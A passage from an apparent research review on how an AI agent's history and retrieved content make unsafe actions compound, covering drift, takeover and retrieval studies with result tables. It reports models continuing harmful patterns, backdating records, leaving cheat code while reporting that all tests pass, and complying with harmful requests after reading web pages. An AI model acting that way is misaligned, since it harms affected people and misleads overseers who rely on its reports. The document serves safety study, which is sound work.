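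An agent's log can lead it to act unsafely even if the log contains no deviation, because behaviour that was fine in its original setting can become a bad precedent in another. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gave Claude models a history of harmless interactions, including coding chores in which the user had asked the agent to stop requesting confirmation. In later tasks where skipping a check could do damage, the raw transcripts raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes that the models had written about the interactions usually had a larger effect, from baselines below 1%, and that effect extended from coding to everyday tasks. The models could draw on the user's stated preference as well as their own past conduct, so this isn't pure self-imitation.

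### Self-conditioning: wrong sums lead to more wrong sums

The cleanest evidence that a model's record of its own past outputs can harm its later work comes from an arithmetic task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first word is worth 12 and the second is worth −30, the correct replies are 12 and −18. The model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to keep carrying out a simple procedure.

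Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns was therefore declining as the task went on. One plausible explanation is that a longer context reduces accuracy whatever it contains. The other is that models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning.

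To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, without penalising the model for a wrong total inherited from earlier turns. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy from the first turn has to come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors are the cause, because the length and format stay the same.

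Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further with each increase in the error rate. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, and three very large ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history. But their accuracy also fell as errors were added, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and that this prediction produces both in-context learning and self-conditioning, so that a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a reasonable prediction.

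This experiment meets the definition of compounding because the researchers changed only the history. However, it tested wrong sums, so it is weak evidence about safety failures. Developers train models heavily to refuse harmful actions, and a model that adds badly after seeing bad addition isn't overriding any such training. An agent might also recognise a forbidden email as a mistake more easily than a total that is off by seven.

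Evidence from real tool use is consistent with this but weaker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents, in which a tool call that departed from the usual sequence was associated with a 22.7-point rise in departures at the next call. That figure accounts for differences between models and tasks, but the errors were not randomly assigned, so difficulties in some runs may have caused both departures. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent may also do this because it cannot find a better approach.

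### Remedies: thinking and a shorter history

Thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues propose two reasons. First, these models learned to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right and may weaken the habit of continuing whatever the context contains. Second, the history left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned from scratch each turn, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is correct, a harness that keeps old reasoning in the context might lose some of the benefit.

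Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop its accuracy from falling as the error rate rose, even when the researchers wrote matching reasoning into the history. Asking models to check their earlier answers first did not solve the problem either. The Gemma3 models improved for a while but then collapsed sooner, because the checking used up their context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the checks themselves.

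Errors also cluster within reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counted mistakes within single reasoning traces in which the model had to track a changing state. The model's error rate was 8.9% after an incorrect step and 3.1% after a correct one. Part of this difference is probably due to position, since errors became more common later in a trace and late steps are therefore more likely to follow a mistake.

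The other successful remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer this way, and the shorter the window, the better it did. The method suits running totals because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. It does not suit the office assistant's work, because cutting the history could remove the bad email but could also remove a colleague's warning about it or the policy document that contained the rule.

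### The same harmful answers in different frames

Evidence more closely related to safety comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning and later produced it with examples in the context alone. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether the harmful text itself causes the misalignment or whether the effect depends on how the text is presented.

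The researchers took sets of eight harmful answers, either reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In one version of the prompt, the answers appeared as demonstrations, each following a user's question, with space at the end for the next reply. In another, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. They then put 64 broad questions, many unrelated to money or sport, to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model judged the replies, and human raters checked a sample without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each reply.

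With financial advice, 30.6% of the replies were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. With sports advice, the gap was 31.6 points. One question came from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini told them to cut off all their friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

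Harmful text therefore had almost no effect on Gemini here unless it was presented as behaviour to continue, when the effect was large. Further tests supported this. Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples reduced the rate of misaligned replies to zero. For the harmful documents, adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate from zero to 68%. The same instruction after safe documents produced no misaligned replies, so the instruction alone wasn't the cause.

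The experiment most relevant to agents put the harmful answers into a real conversation history, either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as the output of tools it had called. The last message asked a new question and, in some cases, also told the model to continue the earlier pattern.

| Share of misaligned replies | Assistant's replies, new question only | Assistant's replies, told to continue | Tool output, new question only | Tool output, told to continue |
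| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Eight harmful replies presented as the model's own had very little effect on Gemini or Grok until the model was told to continue. Gemini then followed the pattern wherever it came from, while Grok followed it only when it appeared to be Grok's own and largely ignored it in tool output. For Grok, an agent's own log could therefore be a riskier source of examples than the material it retrieves. In the replies they checked from the "told to continue" conditions, human raters found more misalignment than the automatic judge did, so the judge's figures for those conditions are probably too low.

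Other models showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and only a weak effect in Kimi K2.5. They tested the first three with only 32 replies per condition, so they could have missed a true rate of several percent. Several open-weight models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples.

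More examples did not always lead to more harm, unlike in many-shot jailbreaking. With financial demonstrations, Gemini gave misaligned replies about 40% of the time after two to eight examples but only 8% of the time after 64, as it refused more often. This result comes from a single set of examples, so their content might explain some of the drop. A long run of reckless advice may also be easier for the model to recognise as something to refuse. If so, a few lapses could influence a model more than many would.

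### When a log works as a set of examples

The models that passed the test in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* may still be vulnerable to their own history, because Liu and colleagues gave only Gemini and Grok the explicit instruction to continue an assistant's replies. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models. Each of 100 scenarios listed three harmful actions already taken, such as paying for a leaked exam paper and using it to study, and then offered two safe and two unsafe ways to continue. Under a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe option. When one added sentence required them to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they chose an unsafe option in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

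The effect required far fewer examples than many-shot jailbreaking. When the extra sentence was present and only the most recent of the three past actions was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 chose an unsafe action 44% of the time and GPT-5.5 at most 3%. With two harmful actions, the rates were 98% and 76%. When all three past actions were safe, the sentence had little effect on any model. A large part of the effect is probably that the models were obeying an order and inferring its meaning from the history. The result is still relevant to agents because operators often ask for consistency, for example by telling an agent to follow the conventions already used in a project. Rodríguez Salgado did not test such milder wording.

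Some models often chose unsafe actions even without the extra sentence. Under the neutral prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, although Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the order of the options changed. A short harmful history may be enough to cause this in these models, but the experiment had no condition with a neutral prompt and a safe history, so it can't show how much the history contributed. The histories were also brief summaries that Rodríguez Salgado wrote by hand, and thinking was off wherever the provider allowed it. Since thinking removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, these figures could overstate the effect on agents that reason before they act.

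The office assistant's email to the receptionist can work as an example only if it remains in the context and is similar enough to the next decision. A request from the same law firm the next day would qualify, while a spending decision probably would not. The context must also contain little evidence against the example, such as earlier refusals to email outsiders or a colleague's complaint. The model then has to treat the email as a guide to how it should act. Eight harmful replies in Gemini's own history almost never had this effect when the next message was an unrelated question. In a tool loop, though, the next step usually belongs to the same task, so the model may take the run itself as a reason to continue, even if nobody tells it to. Finally, the example's influence has to outweigh the model's safety training and any reasoning it does before acting. The email rule is easier to override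 because no training backs it up.

An operator can fairly easily influence whether a model treats harmful examples as a guide to its own behaviour. In Gemini, a system message that marked the harmful examples as untrusted evidence cut misaligned replies from 40–56% to 0 of 105, even though the user's message still told the model to continue the pattern. Similarly, Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that warnings placed before and after a 205-shot prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Both defences dealt with examples that came from outside the agent. An agent can't treat its whole log as untrusted, because it needs the log to know what it has already done. A harness would therefore have to mark the particular steps that went wrong, and somebody or something would have to notice them first.

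## Whether an agent continues or corrects a run that has already gone wrong

If nobody notices the office assistant's email to the law firm's receptionist, only the assistant can correct the run. In the two-state model, the damage from a first deviation depends heavily on the chance of recovery at each later step. Several research groups have tried to measure something close to that chance.

Current models rarely misbehave in a short test, so researchers supply the bad start themselves. They take or write a history in which an agent has already departed from its instructions, put it in the context of the model they want to test, and let that model choose the next steps, with a correct action still available. For the office assistant, the history might show that it has sent three drafts to outside lawyers, that the ban on outside email is still in the system prompt, and that a fourth lawyer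 is now asking for a copy.

The assistant could send the fourth draft, refuse and say nothing about the first three, or refuse and tell the manager what has happened. The second option ends the deviation but leaves the damage. Studies differ in whether they count it as a recovery, so their results are not always comparable. None of them measures how often runs go wrong, because the researchers set that rate in advance.

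### A simulated fund with two goals

Much of this work concerns goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal set by its system prompt. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a firm's portfolio, and each time step is one quarter of trading. Its system prompt gives it a single goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks serve one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following, regardless of what it writes about its intentions.

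The agent then receives news articles and emails that push it towards the other goal, without any instruction to change goals. For example, an agent whose job is to cut emissions might receive a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns.

The drift score compares a run under this pressure with a baseline run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and an agent that does better than its baseline scores 0. A second score measures inaction, the failure to sell stocks that no longer suit the goal.

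Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs per condition. When the system prompt stated only that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding two sentences that told the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions removed nearly all the drift.

Drift returned when the agent had to change course. In this version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to its real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a few old ones. Across the models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through new purchases.

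The agent did nothing wrong during the temporary phase. But that phase left a long record of actions that were no longer right to take, so the agent had to stop following its past behaviour, much as it would have to after a series of deviations.

### Distance from the system prompt or imitation of the past

Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. One possible reason is that a longer phase puts more text between the system prompt and the current decision. Another is that the agent copies the behaviour already in its context.

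To test whether token distance explained the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after the real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell. They then tested whether pattern-matching explained it by keeping the user messages but replacing the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied these strings could not trade and would get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

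These results favour pattern-matching, but the second test is limited evidence for it. A model that copies gibberish is imitating the form of its past replies, and it may not adopt a goal from them in the same way. Most of the correlations between the two tests were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The tests may also have been too short to show an effect of token distance. They stopped at 32 steps, or roughly 45,000 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues, who found that length mattered more than examples in many-shot attacks, used contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

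In a third test, each model continued from the other's history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own temporary phase, but it bought some after GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's work. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and Sonnet still performed far better in both cases, so the history explained only part of the gap between the models.

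### Newer models that hold their goal until they take over

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made a similar swap the centre of their study. They ran the simulation with GPT-4o-mini and a set of 2025 models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without thinking. They also changed the drift score to

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks)/total budget.

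For a fully invested fund, the new score is the share of money in the wrong stocks, so an agent can return it to zero by selling them. It measures recovery better than the earlier score, which added up purchases over the whole run and so kept counting early mistakes even after the agent had changed course.

Starting from a clean context, every newer model stayed at or very near zero drift through 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from profit towards low-emission stocks, and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With thinking, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.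 Most models varied a great deal from run to run, even though every run began with the same 30 steps.

The contrast is strong evidence that a bad history can change what a model does. Qwen3-235B had the same goal and faced the same kind of pressure in both tests, yet it drifted only after the takeover. However, the inherited history contained praise as well as bad trades, because the simulation sends messages praising an agent's new direction once it starts to drift. After one takeover, Qwen mentioned the fund's growing reputation and the positive recognition it had received. It may have been responding to the praise as much as copying the trades. Takeovers from an equally long GPT-4o-mini run without drift, and from a drifting run with the praise removed, would help separate these effects.

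Real runs can contain the same mixture. If the outside lawyer thanks the office assistant for the draft, the context then contains both the deviation and a reward for it.

### When the goal changes partway through

Menon and colleagues also repeated the goal-switching test with emissions as the temporary goal and profit as the final one. From a clean start, the newer models consistently identified when to switch, and all except Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low drift afterwards.

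In the takeover version, GPT-4o-mini carried out the temporary phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. After a 16-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models mostly put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, so they avoided adding to the earlier error without correcting it.

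Whether keeping old stocks should count as drift is debatable. Menon and colleagues count it because the system prompt explicitly included existing investments in the budget. In one run without a takeover, Qwen identified two holdings as prime candidates for sale and then kept them, citing "no explicit sell orders". That seems closer to excessive caution than to a change of goal. A longer temporary phase may also leave the agent with more to sell, so the worse results after 32 steps do not by themselves show that seeing more examples of the old behaviour makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

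A goal-reversal test used each model's own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change, and ran it for another ten steps. The new context would look to the model like a run in which it had disobeyed its instructions from the beginning.

The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately and reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit. With thinking, Sonnet usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" before planning to sell all its high-emission stocks. The news and emails in the second phase also favoured profit, so the history may not be the only reason the other two kept pursuing it.

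### Thinking, obedience and a different task

Thinking helped in some of these tests, but less than it did with running totals, where it removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better at reversing its goal but helped it little after a goal switch. Thinking may help less here because a model that has worked out the right goal must still undo its earlier trades, whereas a correct sum replaces a wrong one.

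Recovery does not seem to depend on how firmly a model puts the system prompt above other text. Menon and colleagues tested this by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt and adding a user message that demanded low emissions, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they had reversed their goal without difficulty when the system prompt changed.

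How well a model obeyed the system prompt therefore didn't reliably predict whether it would recover. This makes some sense, because a log of past trades isn't an instruction from anybody. A model can prioritise instructions correctly and still continue its previous behaviour as if it were the normal way to do the job.

The results were more encouraging in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue of patients. Its instructions were to put insured patients first regardless of their condition, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pushed it to treat the sickest first. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the maximum possible number. Among the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. In the goal-switching version, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking did not fully recover.

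Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that the task is simpler, since sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading stocks. The queue also empties as doctors see patients, while a bad investment stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. The office assistant is closer to the fund manager in this respect, or worse off, because it can't unsend a contract.

Drift measures disobedience, which can differ from harm. In the emergency room, for example, an agent with zero drift leaves an uninsured patient in critical condition waiting behind an insured one with a minor complaint.

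### One choice after several harmful ones

*History Anchors* measures harmful choices directly. Rodríguez Salgado had models choose the next step after three harmful ones. In each scenario, the safe options are to stop and notify somebody in authority or to pause and ask for a review, and the unsafe options are to continue the harmful course or escalate it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose an unsafe option, with and without the sentence requiring consistency.

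| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to stay consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 17% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 13% | 55% |

The neutral column is the better measure of recovery because its prompt contains no request to continue. Of the 17 models, eight chose an unsafe option in at most 4% of scenarios, and the other nine did so in 13% to 76%.

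With the added sentence, the smallest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were the most resistant. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the ability to follow demonstrations, which makes large models good at long tasks, also makes them better at continuing a harmful pattern. Smaller models may just be worse at working out the strategy the history implies. Choosing a small model still isn't a dependable safeguard. In one scenario about concealed infections, 16 of the 17 models, including Haiku 4.5, chose an unsafe option.

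Some choices were worse than anything in the history. In another scenario, a graduate student had discarded inconvenient survey responses, and an adviser now asked for the raw data. Under the neutral prompt, 16 models handed it over. When told to stay consistent, 13 chose an unsafe option, and nine of those chose the most serious one, backdating a document to claim that the exclusions had been planned from the start. This is compounding, though only in a single choice from a fixed list and under an instruction that encouraged it.

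The exact rates in the table are less certain than they look, because each comes from a single answer per scenario. In a later test, Rodríguez Salgado varied the number of harmful past actions. The condition with three harmful actions and the consistency sentence should have matched the table's right-hand column, but Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe option about 70% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 22% to 5%. These gaps are small next to a rise from 0% to over 90%, but large enough to make the ranking of similar models unreliable.

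### Taking over real work

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), more recent models took over runs that had already gone wrong and had to find the problem themselves. In each session, a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. The new model received the earlier messages and files. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

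Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 97% of the tasks when they started from scratch and 81% when they took over runs that already contained someone else's cheating. The takeover score was 98% for Gemini 4 Argon, 84% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of the drop must come from the added difficulty of finding and reporting the cheating. But the models often noticed it and left it in place. Across the five models, 56 of 165 coding takeovers failed, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code.

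In one session, Kimi K3 had made the code pass a faulty test by adding a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input. When Opus 5.5 took over, it correctly said the test contained a typo, but it kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra instead deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task, the earlier model had edited the test. This time Opus restored the original and Astra kept the edited version. A model's success in one takeover is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the next, even when the tasks are similar.

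Showing the new model exactly what had changed helped with one type of cheating far more than the other. Edited tests remained in one of 18 runs, down from 17, while code written to pass a faulty test remained in 16 of 24, down from 22. The model had apparently left the edited tests in place because it didn't detect the edits. Code written to pass a faulty test mostly remained for another reason, perhaps because the model avoids returning code that fails a test.

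More reasoning seems to help these models too. At a higher effort setting, takeover scores rose for five of the six models tested, including from 64% to 79% for Opus 5.5. The margins of error for Opus are about ±16 points, so the size of its improvement is uncertain.

None of these studies shows whether a model does harm because of the history or because it would have accepted the harmful aim anyway. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In each of 20 simulated workplace scenarios, they either gave a model a harmful request directly or had it inherit a session already carrying out the same request, with the single instruction "Continue". A Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals generated the histories. The researchers used a protected log to count only new harmful actions by the model under test.

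| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Three of the four models had rates of harm 30 to 45 percentage points higher when they inherited the work than when they were asked for it outright. A refusal test with direct requests would have missed much of that risk. The individual figures are rough because they come from 20 scenarios with one run of each, but nearly all the scenarios whose outcome changed did so in the same direction.

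Each inherited session ended with a harmful tool call that the previous model had requested but the harness had not yet executed. This pending call may account for much of the effect. When Wu, Ying and colleagues gave DeepSeek shorter portions of the same histories, it did no harm in 60 runs. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60, and in all six the portion ended with a complete tool call. Completing a pending action may be a different weakness from imitating a long record of bad behaviour. DeepSeek's lack of harm is not proof of recovery, because all 60 of its runs timed out or ended unresolved without finishing the task safely.

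### How far forced and borrowed histories can be trusted

The main objection to these experiments is that the models didn't make the mistakes they inherited. GPT-5.5 would probably not have paid for a leaked exam paper, so its response to a history where it did may not matter much in practice. But models do sometimes inherit runs from other models. A harness may switch to a cheaper model for easy steps, or to a stronger one when the first gets stuck. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that in coding work, a stronger model did better after such a switch when it received less of the weaker model's history. That result concerns the quality of the work rather than its safety, but it suggests that a full log can hinder the model that inherits it.

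Testing a model on another model's history could also make it look better than it is. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes an "inertia bias" in research agents, which persist with a flawed plan because the earlier actions were their own, even after new results show that the plan should change. If authorship has this effect, a model may abandon another model's mistakes more readily than its own. Two models failed the goal-reversal test with histories they had produced themselves, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. However, those histories began with the models following their instructions, and a model that does so for 15 steps may differ from one that was inclined to break them.

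Small samples are a more serious problem for the stock-trading results. The main takeover test uses a single drifting run by GPT-4o-mini. Its ten continuations vary the stocks and messages, but they all start from that run, and another run might have been easier or harder to correct. The emergency-room test used only five random seeds. Even ten recoveries out of ten would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, so GPT-5.1's record does not show that it always recovers.

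Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. The original instructions did not say whether existing investments counted as part of the budget, and GPT-5-mini often failed to recover fully after a takeover. When one added sentence clarified this, GPT-5-mini consistently recovered fully. The same sentence changed little for the other models. The ambiguity can therefore explain most of GPT-5-mini's drift, but not the behaviour of Qwen3-235B, which kept buying the wrong stocks under the clearer wording.

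Even with these caveats, the evidence supports the claim that a model can keep to its goal almost perfectly from a clean start but fail to return to it from a bad one. Thirty clean steps in a test are therefore weak evidence of what the model will do at step 31 if step 30 goes wrong. The size of the problem depends on the model and the task. Current models differ widely when they take over a run that has gone wrong, which suggests that the problem isn't an unavoidable result of running a model in a loop.

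The histories in these studies are also much worse than a typical lapse. They contain 30 steps of drift, three harmful actions in a row, or a harmful tool call awaiting execution. The office assistant's history at step 13 would contain one mild lapse, an email, among a dozen harmless steps. Even when instructed to stay consistent, GPT-5.5 almost never chose an unsafe action if only one of the previous three was harmful, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose one. Some models may therefore recover easily from a single lapse, but none of these experiments began with a small safety lapse that the model had made by itself.

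## Retrieved content that weakens refusals without an attacker

The tool results that fill most of an agent's context might weaken a model's refusals even if nobody meant any harm and the agent has made no mistakes. The refusals in question mostly come from training, not from company rules. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant, which can now search the web, how to fake symptoms to get a prescription for amphetamines. In a chat, most models would refuse. With a search tool, the refusal might wear down in a loop:

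1. Instead of refusing, the assistant runs a cautious search, for instance on how doctors diagnose attention disorders.
2. The results are ordinary medical pages, which make the request look like routine research.
3. The assistant's next query is more specific, because it uses what the assistant has just read.
4. After several rounds, the assistant gives an answer that goes further than anything it would have written without searching.

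If each search makes the next one more likely to be harmful, the failure compounds. But a harmful final answer doesn't prove that this happened, because a single page could be enough to prevent the refusal, and the later searches might make no difference. To distinguish these two cases, an experiment has to vary the number of searches or change what a search returns partway through a run.

### The same models with and without retrieval

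Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models the same prompts without retrieval, with Wikipedia access and with web access. Four were open-weight, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. Prompts from BBQ and AIR-Bench tested for social bias, while XSTest and SafeArena supplied harmful requests. A separate model scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the least biased or the safest. The table shows averages over the five models.

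| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate, BBQ | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Refusal rate, AIR-Bench | 75% | 53% | 52% |
| Refusal rate, XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Refusal rate, SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% |
| Bias score, BBQ | 4.38 | 3.13 | 3.17 |
| Bias score, AIR-Bench | 3.85 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Safety score, XSTest | 4.91 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Safety score, SafeArena | 4.54 | 3.96 | 3.81 |

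Access to Wikipedia lowered refusal rates by 17 to 22 percentage points. Expanding access to the whole web lowered them by only another one to seven points and did not lower the bias scores further. Nearly all of the decline in these averages therefore came from adding Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues conclude that safety declines as access broadens. On both bias tests, Llama with retrieval refused less often than a version without retrieval whose trained refusals had been removed. Refusal rates fell less in larger models. On SafeArena, access to Wikipedia cut the smallest Gemma model's refusal rate from 82% to 24% and the largest model's from 91% to 70%.

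A further test on Llama 3.2 3B varied the amount of retrieval. One version of the agent sent a single query to Wikipedia and read one document. Another ran four rounds of queries and retrieved ten documents in each. The single document accounted for most of the drop in safety, and the extra rounds added little. Better search terms raised the share of relevant documents found from 17% to 50% but didn't reduce safety further.

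This looks like a one-time drop in safety, since a compounding effect should have made four rounds clearly worse than one. However, the test may have been unlikely to produce compounding, because it used one small model and an encyclopaedia, which contains few of the practical details that would make later queries more dangerous.

The comparison also does not isolate the cause, because the agents had both tools and instructions to search and answer. Having tools can lower refusals before a model reads any results. Adding safety instructions raised the web agents' average refusal rate on SafeArena from 61% to 70%, still well below the 84% without retrieval.

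### One page delivered in four ways

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used a test framework they call AgentREVEAL to separate the effect of the retrieved text from the rest of the agent's setting. They took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and collected 1,405 real, unaltered web pages on the same topics. GPT-4 rated each page's relevance to the behaviour from 1 to 5, and its stance from 1 (opposes the behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). The collection has at most one page per stance level for each behaviour, and every page has a relevance of at least 3.

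Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the requests in four ways. GPT-4o scored their answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harm score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The text of the page and the request, in one prompt | 2.47 |
| Fetch first, ask later | A harmless message asking it to fetch the page, then the request in the next message | 2.44 |
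| Agent | One message asking it to open the page and carry out the request based on the content | 2.66 |

Pasting the page into the prompt accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise from the control to the agent, so most of the effect doesn't require a tool. The effect disappeared when the researchers swapped in pages on unrelated topics, and the agent's average fell to 1.72, slightly below the control.

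Nawal and colleagues attribute the gap between the agent and the fetch-first condition to commitment bias, their term for a model being less likely to refuse once it has fetched a page for a harmful request. Fetching first, in response to a harmless message, avoids that commitment. The extra message is not the main reason for the lower score. In a follow-up with six of the models, adding a harmless greeting before the usual agent request lowered the score by only 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for fetching first.

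This resembles compounding on a very small scale, since one step towards a harmful goal makes the next step worse. The effect is modest, about 0.2 points. The user also asked for the fetch, so the model didn't take the first step on its own. The direction was the same in five of six commercial models, but DeepSeek-V3 did more harm when it fetched first.

### Why pages that warn against a behaviour still raise compliance

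The agent's answers were more harmful after pages that enabled the behaviour (average score 2.91) than after pages that opposed it (2.25), but even opposing pages raised the score well above the control's 1.80. Seven of the eight models complied more after reading an opposing page than after reading nothing, although the difference was statistically reliable in only five. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read, but wrote one after fetching a guide that teaches fire wardens how to respond to bomb threats.

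Nawal and colleagues think the page brings up the topic and the model then supplies the harmful detail it learned in training. To check this, they examined cases in which an opposing page had made the answers of two Qwen models more harmful. The pages scored about 2 for harm and the answers above 4 on the same scale, so the models could not simply have copied the harm. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page, but this is weak evidence by itself because a paraphrase would also contain many new sequences.

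A more informative comparison used answers that the same models gave with their refusals disabled and no page to read. The agent's answer shared more vocabulary with the no-page answer than with the page in 79% of cases for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, though there were only 25 answers in total.

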